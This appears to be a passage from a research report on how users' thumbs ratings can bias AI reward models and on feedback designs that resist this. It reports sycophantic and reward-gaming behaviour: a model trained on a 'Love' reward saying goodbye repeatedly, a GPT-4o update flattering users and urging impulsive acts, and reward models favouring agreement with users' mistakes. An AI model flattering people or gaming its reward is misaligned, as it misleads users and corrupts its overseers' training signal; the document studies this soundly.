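Both versions trained on the Love reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without it. The version that gave the reward more weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the version that gave the reward less weight.

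This case resembles the illustration, although nobody in it was rationalizing a decision. One kind of message got more positive reactions for a reason unrelated to its quality, and training made that kind of message more common. If users rate answers higher after acting on them, a similar process could produce an assistant that pushes people to act. That would be harder to notice than repeated goodbyes, since firm advice often looks helpful.

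### Training on swapped labels

Wu tested how much incorrect labels in the training data degrade a reward model. The data were 160,800 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset, with one answer in each pair labeled preferred and the other rejected. Wu swapped the labels in some pairs, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on another 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

The strength of the reward signal was the average amount by which the preferred answer outscored the rejected one. It halved in a model with 86 million parameters when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and in a model with 2 billion when 32.6% were wrong. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, changed much less, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped.

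Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Swapping 10% of the labels at random reduces A's share to 66%, and its lead in Bradley–Terry score falls from 0.85 to 0.66. A still has the higher score, so a test of accuracy would count the model as correct. Random swaps pull every preference towards 50%, but they can't reverse one unless they affect more than half of the labels.

Rationalization can reverse the order with far fewer changes. In the illustration, a b of 0.15 turns 3% of the hedged answer's ratings and 10.5% of the directive answer's ratings from thumbs down to thumbs up, which is less than 7% of all ratings if the two answers receive equal numbers. This is enough because all the changes are in the same direction and most of them benefit one answer. A developer therefore can't treat Wu's 16.3% and 32.6% as safe limits for this kind of error.

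Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, selecting pairs by how difficult they were. Swapping labels on the pairs with the clearest differences left most of the signal intact, but swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. This could matter if rationalization is strongest after close choices, as dissonance theory predicts. But the swaps didn't favour answers that people act on, so they did not test the bias itself.

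Wu tested how wrong labels affect the answers that users would receive by using best-of-N, in which a reward model scores several answers to a prompt and the highest-scoring one is chosen. The test used 200 prompts with up to 64 answers each, and Wu measured the quality of the chosen answers with a separate reward model trained on the original labels. When half of the training labels were wrong, the chosen answers were no better than answers picked at random. Yet the faulty reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of available answers grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

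### A test of Anthropic's reward model

In the Claude data, conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train AI assistants also favours the answers that create this risk. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which, for example, a user asks the assistant to make a decision for him. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply, such as one that simply makes the decision.

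A different Claude model wrote 32 replies to each of the 360 prompts, and the model that had written the conversations judged whether each reply was disempowering. Sharma and colleagues then scored the replies with a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and picked the highest-scoring of N replies to each prompt (best-of-N). Increasing N did not substantially change the share of picked replies that were disempowering.

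The reward model didn't strongly favour disempowering replies, even though one might have expected it to from the thumbs ratings. This is evidence against assuming that any bias in those ratings passes straight into a model. The reward model didn't discourage such replies either, so a developer couldn't rely on it to correct a bias from another source.

The test was limited by its artificial prompts and by a judging model that sometimes classified similar replies differently. The test also measured whether replies were disempowering, not whether people would act on them. And a reward model trained mostly on annotators' comparisons could pass the test even if one trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would fail it.

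Combining several rewards can also limit the effect of a bias in one of them. Suppose a developer adds a second reward, based on ratings from people who haven't acted, which correctly scores the hedged answer 0.05 higher than the directive one. The thumbs reward scores the directive answer 0.025 higher. If the two rewards use the same scale and their weights add up to 1, the directive answer wins only when the thumbs reward has more than two-thirds of the weight. At lower weights, the thumbs reward would still narrow the hedged answer's lead.

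Individual examples are less reassuring than the overall result. In one, a user has drafted a text asking a roommate to pay the utility bills on time and wonders whether to send it. The reward model gave 1.026 to a reply that told the user to "Send it" and 0.626 to a reply that made similar points but ended by asking what the user was afraid of. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference would give the first reply about a 60% chance of being preferred. But Sharma and colleagues chose the example to show the reward model preferring a disempowering reply, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The first reply may also have scored higher because it answered the user's question more directly.

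### The GPT‑4o update

The best-known case of thumbs ratings contributing to unwanted behaviour is an update to GPT‑4o that made the model more flattering. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The reward based on thumbs ratings was one of several changes in the update, which also included better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the flattery worse. This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings.

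OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of data it had added to training. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly wrong. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery at that stage, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

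OpenAI later changed its training and how it uses feedback. In its first statement about the update, OpenAI said it was revising its use of feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, it said it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, and using the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest version of GPT‑4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT‑5 model scored 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying ones. The models differed in other ways too, so the new reward may not explain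 the whole improvement.

### Flattery and rationalization

The GPT‑4o update is much better evidence about flattery than about rationalization. Flattery can please users as soon as they read it. If an assistant tells a man that his angry message to his brother is brave and honest, he may press thumbs up and never send it. Rationalization can raise users' ratings only after they have made a decision. OpenAI hasn't reported how many of the users who rated the updated model had acted on its answers, so the episode can't show whether rationalization played any part.

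In the formula, flattery affects q because it can raise a rating before anyone acts. It can also affect p. OpenAI said that the update sometimes urged users to act on impulse, and some may have done so. Their ratings could then have risen both because the answer pleased them and because they had a decision to defend.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) provide more direct evidence that reward models can favour agreement in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. Using best-of-N made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

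Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, who are also the most likely to act on the answers. So a developer who found that users rated agreeable answers higher than annotators did wouldn't know whether the cause was the users' own mistaken beliefs, flattery or rationalization.

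The difference between rationalization and sycophancy affects what a developer should correct. A man leaning against writing to his brother might get an answer that tells him to write today. If he follows the advice and then rationalizes his decision, he may rate the answer too highly even though it didn't flatter him. A penalty for sycophancy would not offset that inflated rating.

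## Ways to collect feedback that resist the bias

Penalising flattery does not remove rationalization, so a developer worried about rationalization has to collect ratings differently. The developer can change when people rate an answer, who rates it, and what they see beforehand. The table compares six designs by how they handle selection, rationalization and outcome information.

| Design | Effect on the rating | Main cost | How it can fail |
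|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before acting | Removes selection by action, outcome information and most rationalization | Interrupts users | Rewards answers that only look good |
| Randomizing when users rate | Measures rationalization across many users | Thousands of ratings | Different people respond at different times |
| Blind rating by people who did not act | Removes selection by action, rationalization and outcome information | Raters' pay and users' privacy | Raters don't know the user's situation |
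| Showing the unused alternative | Adds a comparison with what the user passed up | A second answer to write and read | Users may run down what they rejected |
| Measuring results directly | Replaces opinions with outcomes | Tracking what users do | The easiest results to measure may not matter most |
| Delayed or simulated hindsight | Adds outcome information | Waiting, or building a simulation | Few people reply, or the simulation is wrong |

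### Rating before acting

The developer can ask for a rating as soon as the user has had time to read the answer, before they decide whether to act on it. At that point, users have no decision to defend and don't know the result. If everyone responds, the ratings come from both people who will act on the answer and people who won't, so selection doesn't distort the average. The developer should ask quickly because people can start to favour an option while they are still deciding, as Brownstein's bettors did.

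The developer could hide the copy button until the man rates the draft to his brother. But a user in a hurry may press thumbs up or thumbs down just to reach the button. Asking in only one conversation in a hundred could limit the annoyance.

A false claim that the user can't check raises early ratings as much as a true one would. Asking for a rating can also affect what the user does next. For example, someone who has just approved a draft may feel they ought to send it.

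The wording of a question matters whenever the developer asks it. *Are you glad you sent this?* is about the man's decision, while *How well is this written?* is about the draft. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports three studies in which changing the question, training people or showing them extra information altered the preferences they expressed. A developer who compares early and late ratings should therefore use the same wording both times.

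### Blind rating by people who did not act

In a blind rating, the developer shows the request and the answer to other people without telling them whether the user liked the answer or acted on it. Users mostly act on answers they like, but that doesn't affect these ratings, just as it doesn't affect ratings from paid annotators.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether raters have stable preferences. The developer can repeat some items in a later session, reword others and randomize the order of the answers. Survey researchers have found that results change considerably when people can answer "I don't know", so a rating form could include that option.

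Users may rate an answer higher than blind raters do because they understand their own situation better, so the gap between the two ratings doesn't measure rationalization. Using blind raters also means showing a private message to strangers, which requires the user's permission. An AI judge would be cheaper, but it may have learned the same bias from its training ratings.

### Showing the unused alternative

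If the assistant wrote two drafts and the man sent one, the developer could show him both afterwards and ask which is better. His answer would be the kind of comparison that reward models are normally trained on.

Comparing the sent draft with the rejected one could also make the bias worse, because the man's opinion of the rejected draft may have fallen, as opinions of rejected products did in Brehm's experiment. The developer could instead compare the sent draft with a new one. The man may still defend the draft he sent, but he has no reason to belittle a draft he hadn't seen before.

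Showing alternatives is more useful when they come with facts. A customer who overpaid for a dishwasher needs to know that a cheaper one would have met the same requirement. In the oracle hindsight version of their method, Liang and colleagues give the evaluator full information about the results, which would expose that kind of omission.

For personal decisions, this design can be unkind. A man who can't take back his message gains little from seeing a better one.

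### Measuring results directly

A developer of coding tools can collect feedback without asking programmers for their opinions by recording whether code passes its tests, whether anyone reports a fault in it, and whether it is still in use a month later. But keeping code is also a decision, and a programmer who spent an afternoon on a suggestion may be reluctant to delete it. Code can also survive because nobody has looked at it. Automated tests are less affected by these problems, though they can check only what someone thought to test.

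The developer should also count the suggestions that programmers rejected. In this invented example, a cautious model and a bold model each show 100 suggestions:

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 20 | 50 |
| Still in use after a month | 18 | 30 |
| Accepted and later removed | 2 | 20 |
| Share of accepted suggestions still in use | 90% | 60% |

The cautious model has the better survival rate, but the bold one contributed more code that lasted. Which is better depends on how much trouble the removed code caused. If removing a bad suggestion takes as much time as a good one saves, the cautious model scores higher, 16 to 10.

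### Delayed and simulated hindsight

When software can't observe the result, the developer can ask the user about it later. The request should show the original answer again so the user doesn't have to rely on memory. Delayed ratings reflect how things turned out, but they can also reflect rationalization and outcome bias, which makes people rate good advice poorly when bad luck led to a bad result. Many users will never reply. Simulated hindsight, as in Liang and colleagues' method, avoids the wait but depends on a model's prediction of what would have happened.

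### The timing experiment

These designs can reduce rationalization, but a developer may first want to measure how large it is, for example by randomizing when users give their rating. An email program with a built-in assistant would suit this test because it can record when a user reads a draft, sends it and receives a reply.

The program would randomly assign users who ask for a draft to an early or a late group. The early group would give a thumbs up or down after reading the draft but before deciding whether to send it. The late group would do so just after sending it, before any reply. The analysis would compare the late ratings with early ratings from users who went on to send their drafts, so that selection would be the same in both sets.

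The number of ratings needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of thumbs up before and after sending. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm if sending has no effect, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The developer needs about 3,550 ratings per group to detect a rise from 70% to 73%, and about 32,600 to detect a rise from 70% to 71%.

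The early group has to be larger than this because some of its members won't send their drafts. If 45% send them, the developer needs about 7,900 early ratings to get 3,550 from senders.

Asking the same people twice would take fewer users, but an early rating is itself a commitment. Someone who pressed thumbs up may press it again to be consistent, even after changing their mind. To check for this, a third group could rate both before and after sending. If its later ratings differed from those of the group that rated only after sending, that would suggest the early question had affected them.

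The early question might also change who sends the draft. If it made people notice faults and drop weak drafts, the people in the early group who still sent theirs would be unusually satisfied, and the experiment would underestimate rationalization. The developer should check that the same share of each group sends the draft.

If the shares differ, the developer can compare everyone in the two groups, provided the program also asks non-senders in the late group for ratings. But if 45% of people send and their ratings rise by 3 points, the average for everyone rises by only 1.35 points. Detecting that rise from a 70% baseline would take about 17,800 ratings per group. People who decide against sending may also lower their opinion of the draft, which would shrink the difference further.

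The late ratings also come after more time has passed, so the experiment can't completely separate the effect of sending from the effect of a few extra minutes. A short gap between reading and sending reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Unequal response rates

Random assignment doesn't help if different kinds of people answer the early and late questions. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives typical response rates of 0.5% to 5% for AI products. At those rates, getting 3,550 ratings per group would mean asking 71,000 to 710,000 senders in each.

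A small difference in who responds could produce the entire effect. Suppose 70% of senders like their draft both before and after sending it. In the early group, 5% of both satisfied and dissatisfied people respond, so 70% of the ratings are positive. In the late group, the response rate is the same for satisfied people but 4.3% for dissatisfied people, so 73% of the ratings are positive even though nobody has changed their mind.

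It is better to choose a few thousand users at random and try hard to get an answer from each, for example by paying them. The developer can then calculate how much any remaining difference in response rates could affect the results. Suppose 60% of senders in the early group respond and 70% of their ratings are positive, while 57% in the late group respond and 73% of their ratings are positive. If everyone who responds late would also have responded early, then 5% of the early raters would not have responded if asked later.

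The comparable early figure is 68.4% if those extra raters all pressed thumbs up and 73.7% if they all pressed thumbs down. The real change after sending could therefore range from a rise of 4.6 points to a fall of 0.7, even before allowing for chance. The developer would need more equal response rates to be confident that ratings had risen.

### When businesses ask for reviews

Research on consumer reviews shows that timing can strongly affect who responds. Jung, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *When to Ask Customers for Feedback [Best Practices]*, describe two randomized experiments that varied how long after a purchase or trip customers received a reminder to write a review. The experiments included more than 300,000 customers of two South Korean online marketplaces, one selling travel and the other clothing.

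Early reminders reduced the share of customers who posted reviews. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Seeking reviews from online buyers?* (2023) reports that 6.32% of travel customers who received a reminder the day after their activity posted a review within a week, compared with 12% of those who received none. A reminder after nine days made no difference, and one after 13 days increased the number of reviews. The researchers think people resist early reminders because they feel like pressure. The effect was stronger among younger customers of a clothing site.

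The timing of reminders had almost no effect on the ratings. This suggests that a developer shouldn't expect more accurate ratings just from asking a few days later. It doesn't show that rationalization is absent, because all the customers rated their trips in hindsight.

A reminder can also change the mix of opinions. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, analysed 189,842 hotel bookings on a European travel site. The site randomly sent customers their first reminder one, two, five or nine days after a trip. The researchers counted a review as extreme if it gave the hotel the top score of 6 or a score of 3 or less. Among reviews written on the first day after a trip, 55% were extreme for customers who were due a reminder that day, compared with 61% for other customers.

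Brandes and colleagues think that people with moderate opinions tend to forget to leave a review, and that a reminder prompts some of them to do it. With reminders, very good and very bad reviews both became less common, so the average score changed little in most of their comparisons. A developer who looked only at the average would miss the change in who was responding.

Delay may still matter over longer periods. *Does time dull the pain?* (Yang, Wu and Yang) found that hotel reviews posted sooner after a stay were more extreme. *The Impact of Temporal Distance on Online Ratings* (2026), which combined 753,806 hotel reviews with a randomized experiment, found that ratings rose slightly with delay, perhaps because people forget specific annoyances faster than general impressions. The hotel reviewers chose when to post, so differences between prompt and late reviewers could explain some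 of the pattern in their reviews. If memory works similarly for AI advice, a feedback request sent months later could raise ratings even when the advice was no better than it first seemed.

### Encouraging some users to act

The timing experiment compares ratings from people who all chose to send a draft. A randomized encouragement design instead changes how many people act, as the coin flip would in the proposed complaint experiment. Researchers often use such designs when requiring people to act would be unethical or many would refuse, according to *Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression* (2024).

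For example, an assistant could draft invitations to a picnic. A random half of users would see a large send button beside the draft, while the others would have to open a menu. Ten minutes later, before reading any replies, everyone would rate the draft. Suppose the button raises the share of people who send the invitation from 40% to 55%, and raises the share of thumbs up by 0.6 percentage points. By the same formula as in that experiment, the estimated effect of sending is:

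0.6 points / 0.15 = 4 points

Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, set out conditions under which this kind of calculation gives the average effect on people who acted because of the encouragement. Here, those people are the 15% who sent the invitation because of the button. The estimate doesn't apply to the 40% who would have sent it anyway, even though they would give most of the ratings from people who acted.

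The estimate will be too high if the button also raises ratings in some other way, for example by making the draft seem more trustworthy. Dividing by 0.15 magnifies this error. If the button itself adds 0.3 points to the thumbs-up rate, the true effect of sending is only 2 points.

The design also assumes that the encouragement doesn't put anyone off. Pressure can backfire, as it did with Jung and colleagues' reminders. Suppose a message saying *Send it now!* persuades 20% of users to send the invitation but stops 5% who would otherwise have sent it, so the share who send rises by 15 percentage points. If sending raises ratings by 4 points among the people persuaded and by 10 points among those put off, the message raises the average rating by 0.2 × 4 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.3 points. The estimated effect of sending is then 0.3 / 0.15 = 2 points, which is lower than the effect on either group.

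A change to the interface may cause less resistance than a message. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) gives an example from Facebook, in which a randomly chosen share of a user's friends see a collapsed comment box under that user's posts. This makes commenting slightly less convenient for those friends, so researchers can estimate how receiving comments affects the user without asking anyone to write or withhold them.

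Two further conditions are easier to meet. The software must assign the buttons at random, and one user's button must not affect another user's rating, as it could if both were planning the same picnic.

The design needs a lot of data because the encouragement doesn't change what most people do. Detecting a rise of 0.6 points from 70% would take about 91,000 ratings per group. If the encouragement instead raised the share who sent the draft by 30 points, the same 4-point effect would raise ratings by 1.2 points, and about 22,600 ratings per group would be enough.

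Developers should use encouragement only for low-stakes answers, and they should tell users that they run such experiments. Nudging people to send a picnic invitation is harmless, but nudging them to confront a relative, change their medication or leave a job could hurt them. Developers therefore can't use this design for the decisions that dissonance theory predicts people will defend most strongly. For some of those decisions, they could instead encourage a random group to wait a day, so that fewer people in that group would have acted when everyone gave a rating. They shouldn't do this if waiting could cause harm.

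### Weighting by the chance of acting

A developer who already has a large set of ratings can try to correct for selection statistically. Propensity weighting uses recorded information, such as the topic, to estimate each user's chance of acting. It then gives more weight to ratings from people who acted despite a low chance of doing so.

Suppose an assistant drafts 500 work emails and 500 messages to relatives. Users like 90% of the work emails and send 80% of them. They like 60% of the messages to relatives and send 20% of them. Within each type, users who like a draft are no more likely to send it than users who don't. Users like 75% of all 1,000 drafts, but 84% of the 500 they send. Weighting each sent draft by 1 divided by the chance of sending that type counts each work email 1.25 times and each message to a relative 5 times. The weighted figure is 75%, the same as for all 1,000 drafts.

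This weighting works only because topic explains all the selection. In practice, a man is more likely to send his brother a message he likes, and a developer who knows only the topic can't correct for that. Weighting doesn't remove rationalization either. If sending a draft made users 5 percentage points more likely to say they liked it, the weighted figure would be 80%.

Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation shows how badly weighting can do when it leaves out a cause of selection. They studied who leaves feedback rather than who acts, but the statistical problem is similar. They took AI answers that another model had scored and classed 62.5% of them as good. They then simulated users' thumbs ratings, grouped the conversations by topic, and tried to recover the 62.5% from the ratings alone.

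| What affected whether simulated users responded | Error with no correction | Error after weighting by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Topic and satisfaction | 36.3 points | 24.6 points |

When satisfaction affected who responded, a more elaborate model reduced the error to 7.7 points. It started from the assumption that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to respond. But when only topic affected who responded, the same assumption made the model less accurate than simple weighting, with an error of 12.5 points.

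That assumption may be wrong for some products. Columbia Business School describes an analysis of 280 million online reviews that found satisfied customers were more likely to write a review than dissatisfied ones. If satisfied AI users are also more likely to respond, a correction that assumes the opposite could make the estimate less accurate.

Researchers studying recommender systems, such as those that suggest films, face the same problem because people choose what to watch and rate. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) proposes combining a large biased dataset with a small unbiased one, but warns that using the unbiased ratings only to tune a standard correction can leave some bias. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes calculating how wrong the results could be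 if an unrecorded factor affected both what people chose and how they rated it. A few thousand ratings of AI answers, collected from randomly chosen users before they act, could show whether a correction to the main dataset had worked.

### Giving less weight to biased comparisons

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct for bias while training the reward model. They add a number called the rationality parameter, β, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

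P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

When β is 1, this is the standard formula. If β is close to 0, the prediction is about 50% whatever the scores are, so the comparison has almost no effect on training. Developers normally use the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead calculate it separately for each one:

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the person's choice was biased. θ is the value of D at which the comparison's weight, β, falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger test, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a comparison with D = 0.2 kept almost all its weight (β = 0.998), while one with D = 0.6 lost nearly all of it (β = 0.002).

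They tested the method on questions designed to provoke reasoning errors, each with one unbiased and one biased answer. In the main test, three-quarters of the training comparisons favoured the biased answer. Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training with the same β throughout reduced that to less than 2%, while training with the new method raised it to 67.6%. When five-sixths of the comparisons were biased, the figure for the new method was 53.5%.

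The improvement depended on how accurately the judge identified the bias. For the 21 types of bias the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method improved results by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the improvement was at most one point.

Rationalization would be much harder for a judge to recognise. Horter and colleagues' smaller dataset includes the sunk cost fallacy, but the judge could detect it by reading the chosen answer. The draft to the brother can be well written and sensible whether or not the man is overrating it. The transcript may not show whether he sent it.

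Horter and colleagues found that it didn't work for the judge to look only for situations in which rationalization is likely, such as decisions that users can't reverse. On the smaller dataset, a version that considered only whether the question was likely to provoke bias gave the unbiased answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as standard training, while a version that considered only the chosen answer did so 54.6% of the time. Reducing the weight of every comparison from a difficult situation also discards the good judgments that people make in it.

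Even if the developer knew which users had acted on the answer, ignoring their ratings would create a different bias, because those who didn't act tended to like the answer less. In the earlier example of 1,000 readers, leaving out the senders would lower the thumbs-up rate from 60% to 51%, even though nobody had rationalized. Ignoring these ratings would also discard whatever users had learned from acting. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. That risk is greater for a message to a brother than for a question with a provably correct answer.

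### Choosing a design for each kind of answer

For code, measuring results directly is usually best. Automatic tests show whether the code works, and records of later bugs and deletions show whether it stayed useful. Blind reviews by other programmers can cover qualities that tests miss, such as readability. Coding tools are also well suited to the timing experiment because they can log exactly when a programmer accepts a suggestion and when the tests finish.

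For factual questions, the most useful raters are people who did not act on the answer and have time to check it against reliable sources. They don't need to know much about the user, because whether a date or a dosage is correct doesn't depend on what the user did with it. User feedback is still useful when it includes a specific correction, such as when a user reports that a colleague told them a policy no longer exists.

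Personal advice needs a combination of designs, because outsiders lack context, results can take weeks, and it would be wrong to push people into acting. The developer could ask some randomly chosen users to rate the advice before they decide what to do, and pay a separate random group to report back later, whether or not they acted on it. The later survey should have separate questions about what they did, what happened and how good they think the advice was. The man might answer that he sent the message, that his brother hasn't replied, and that he still thinks the draft was good.
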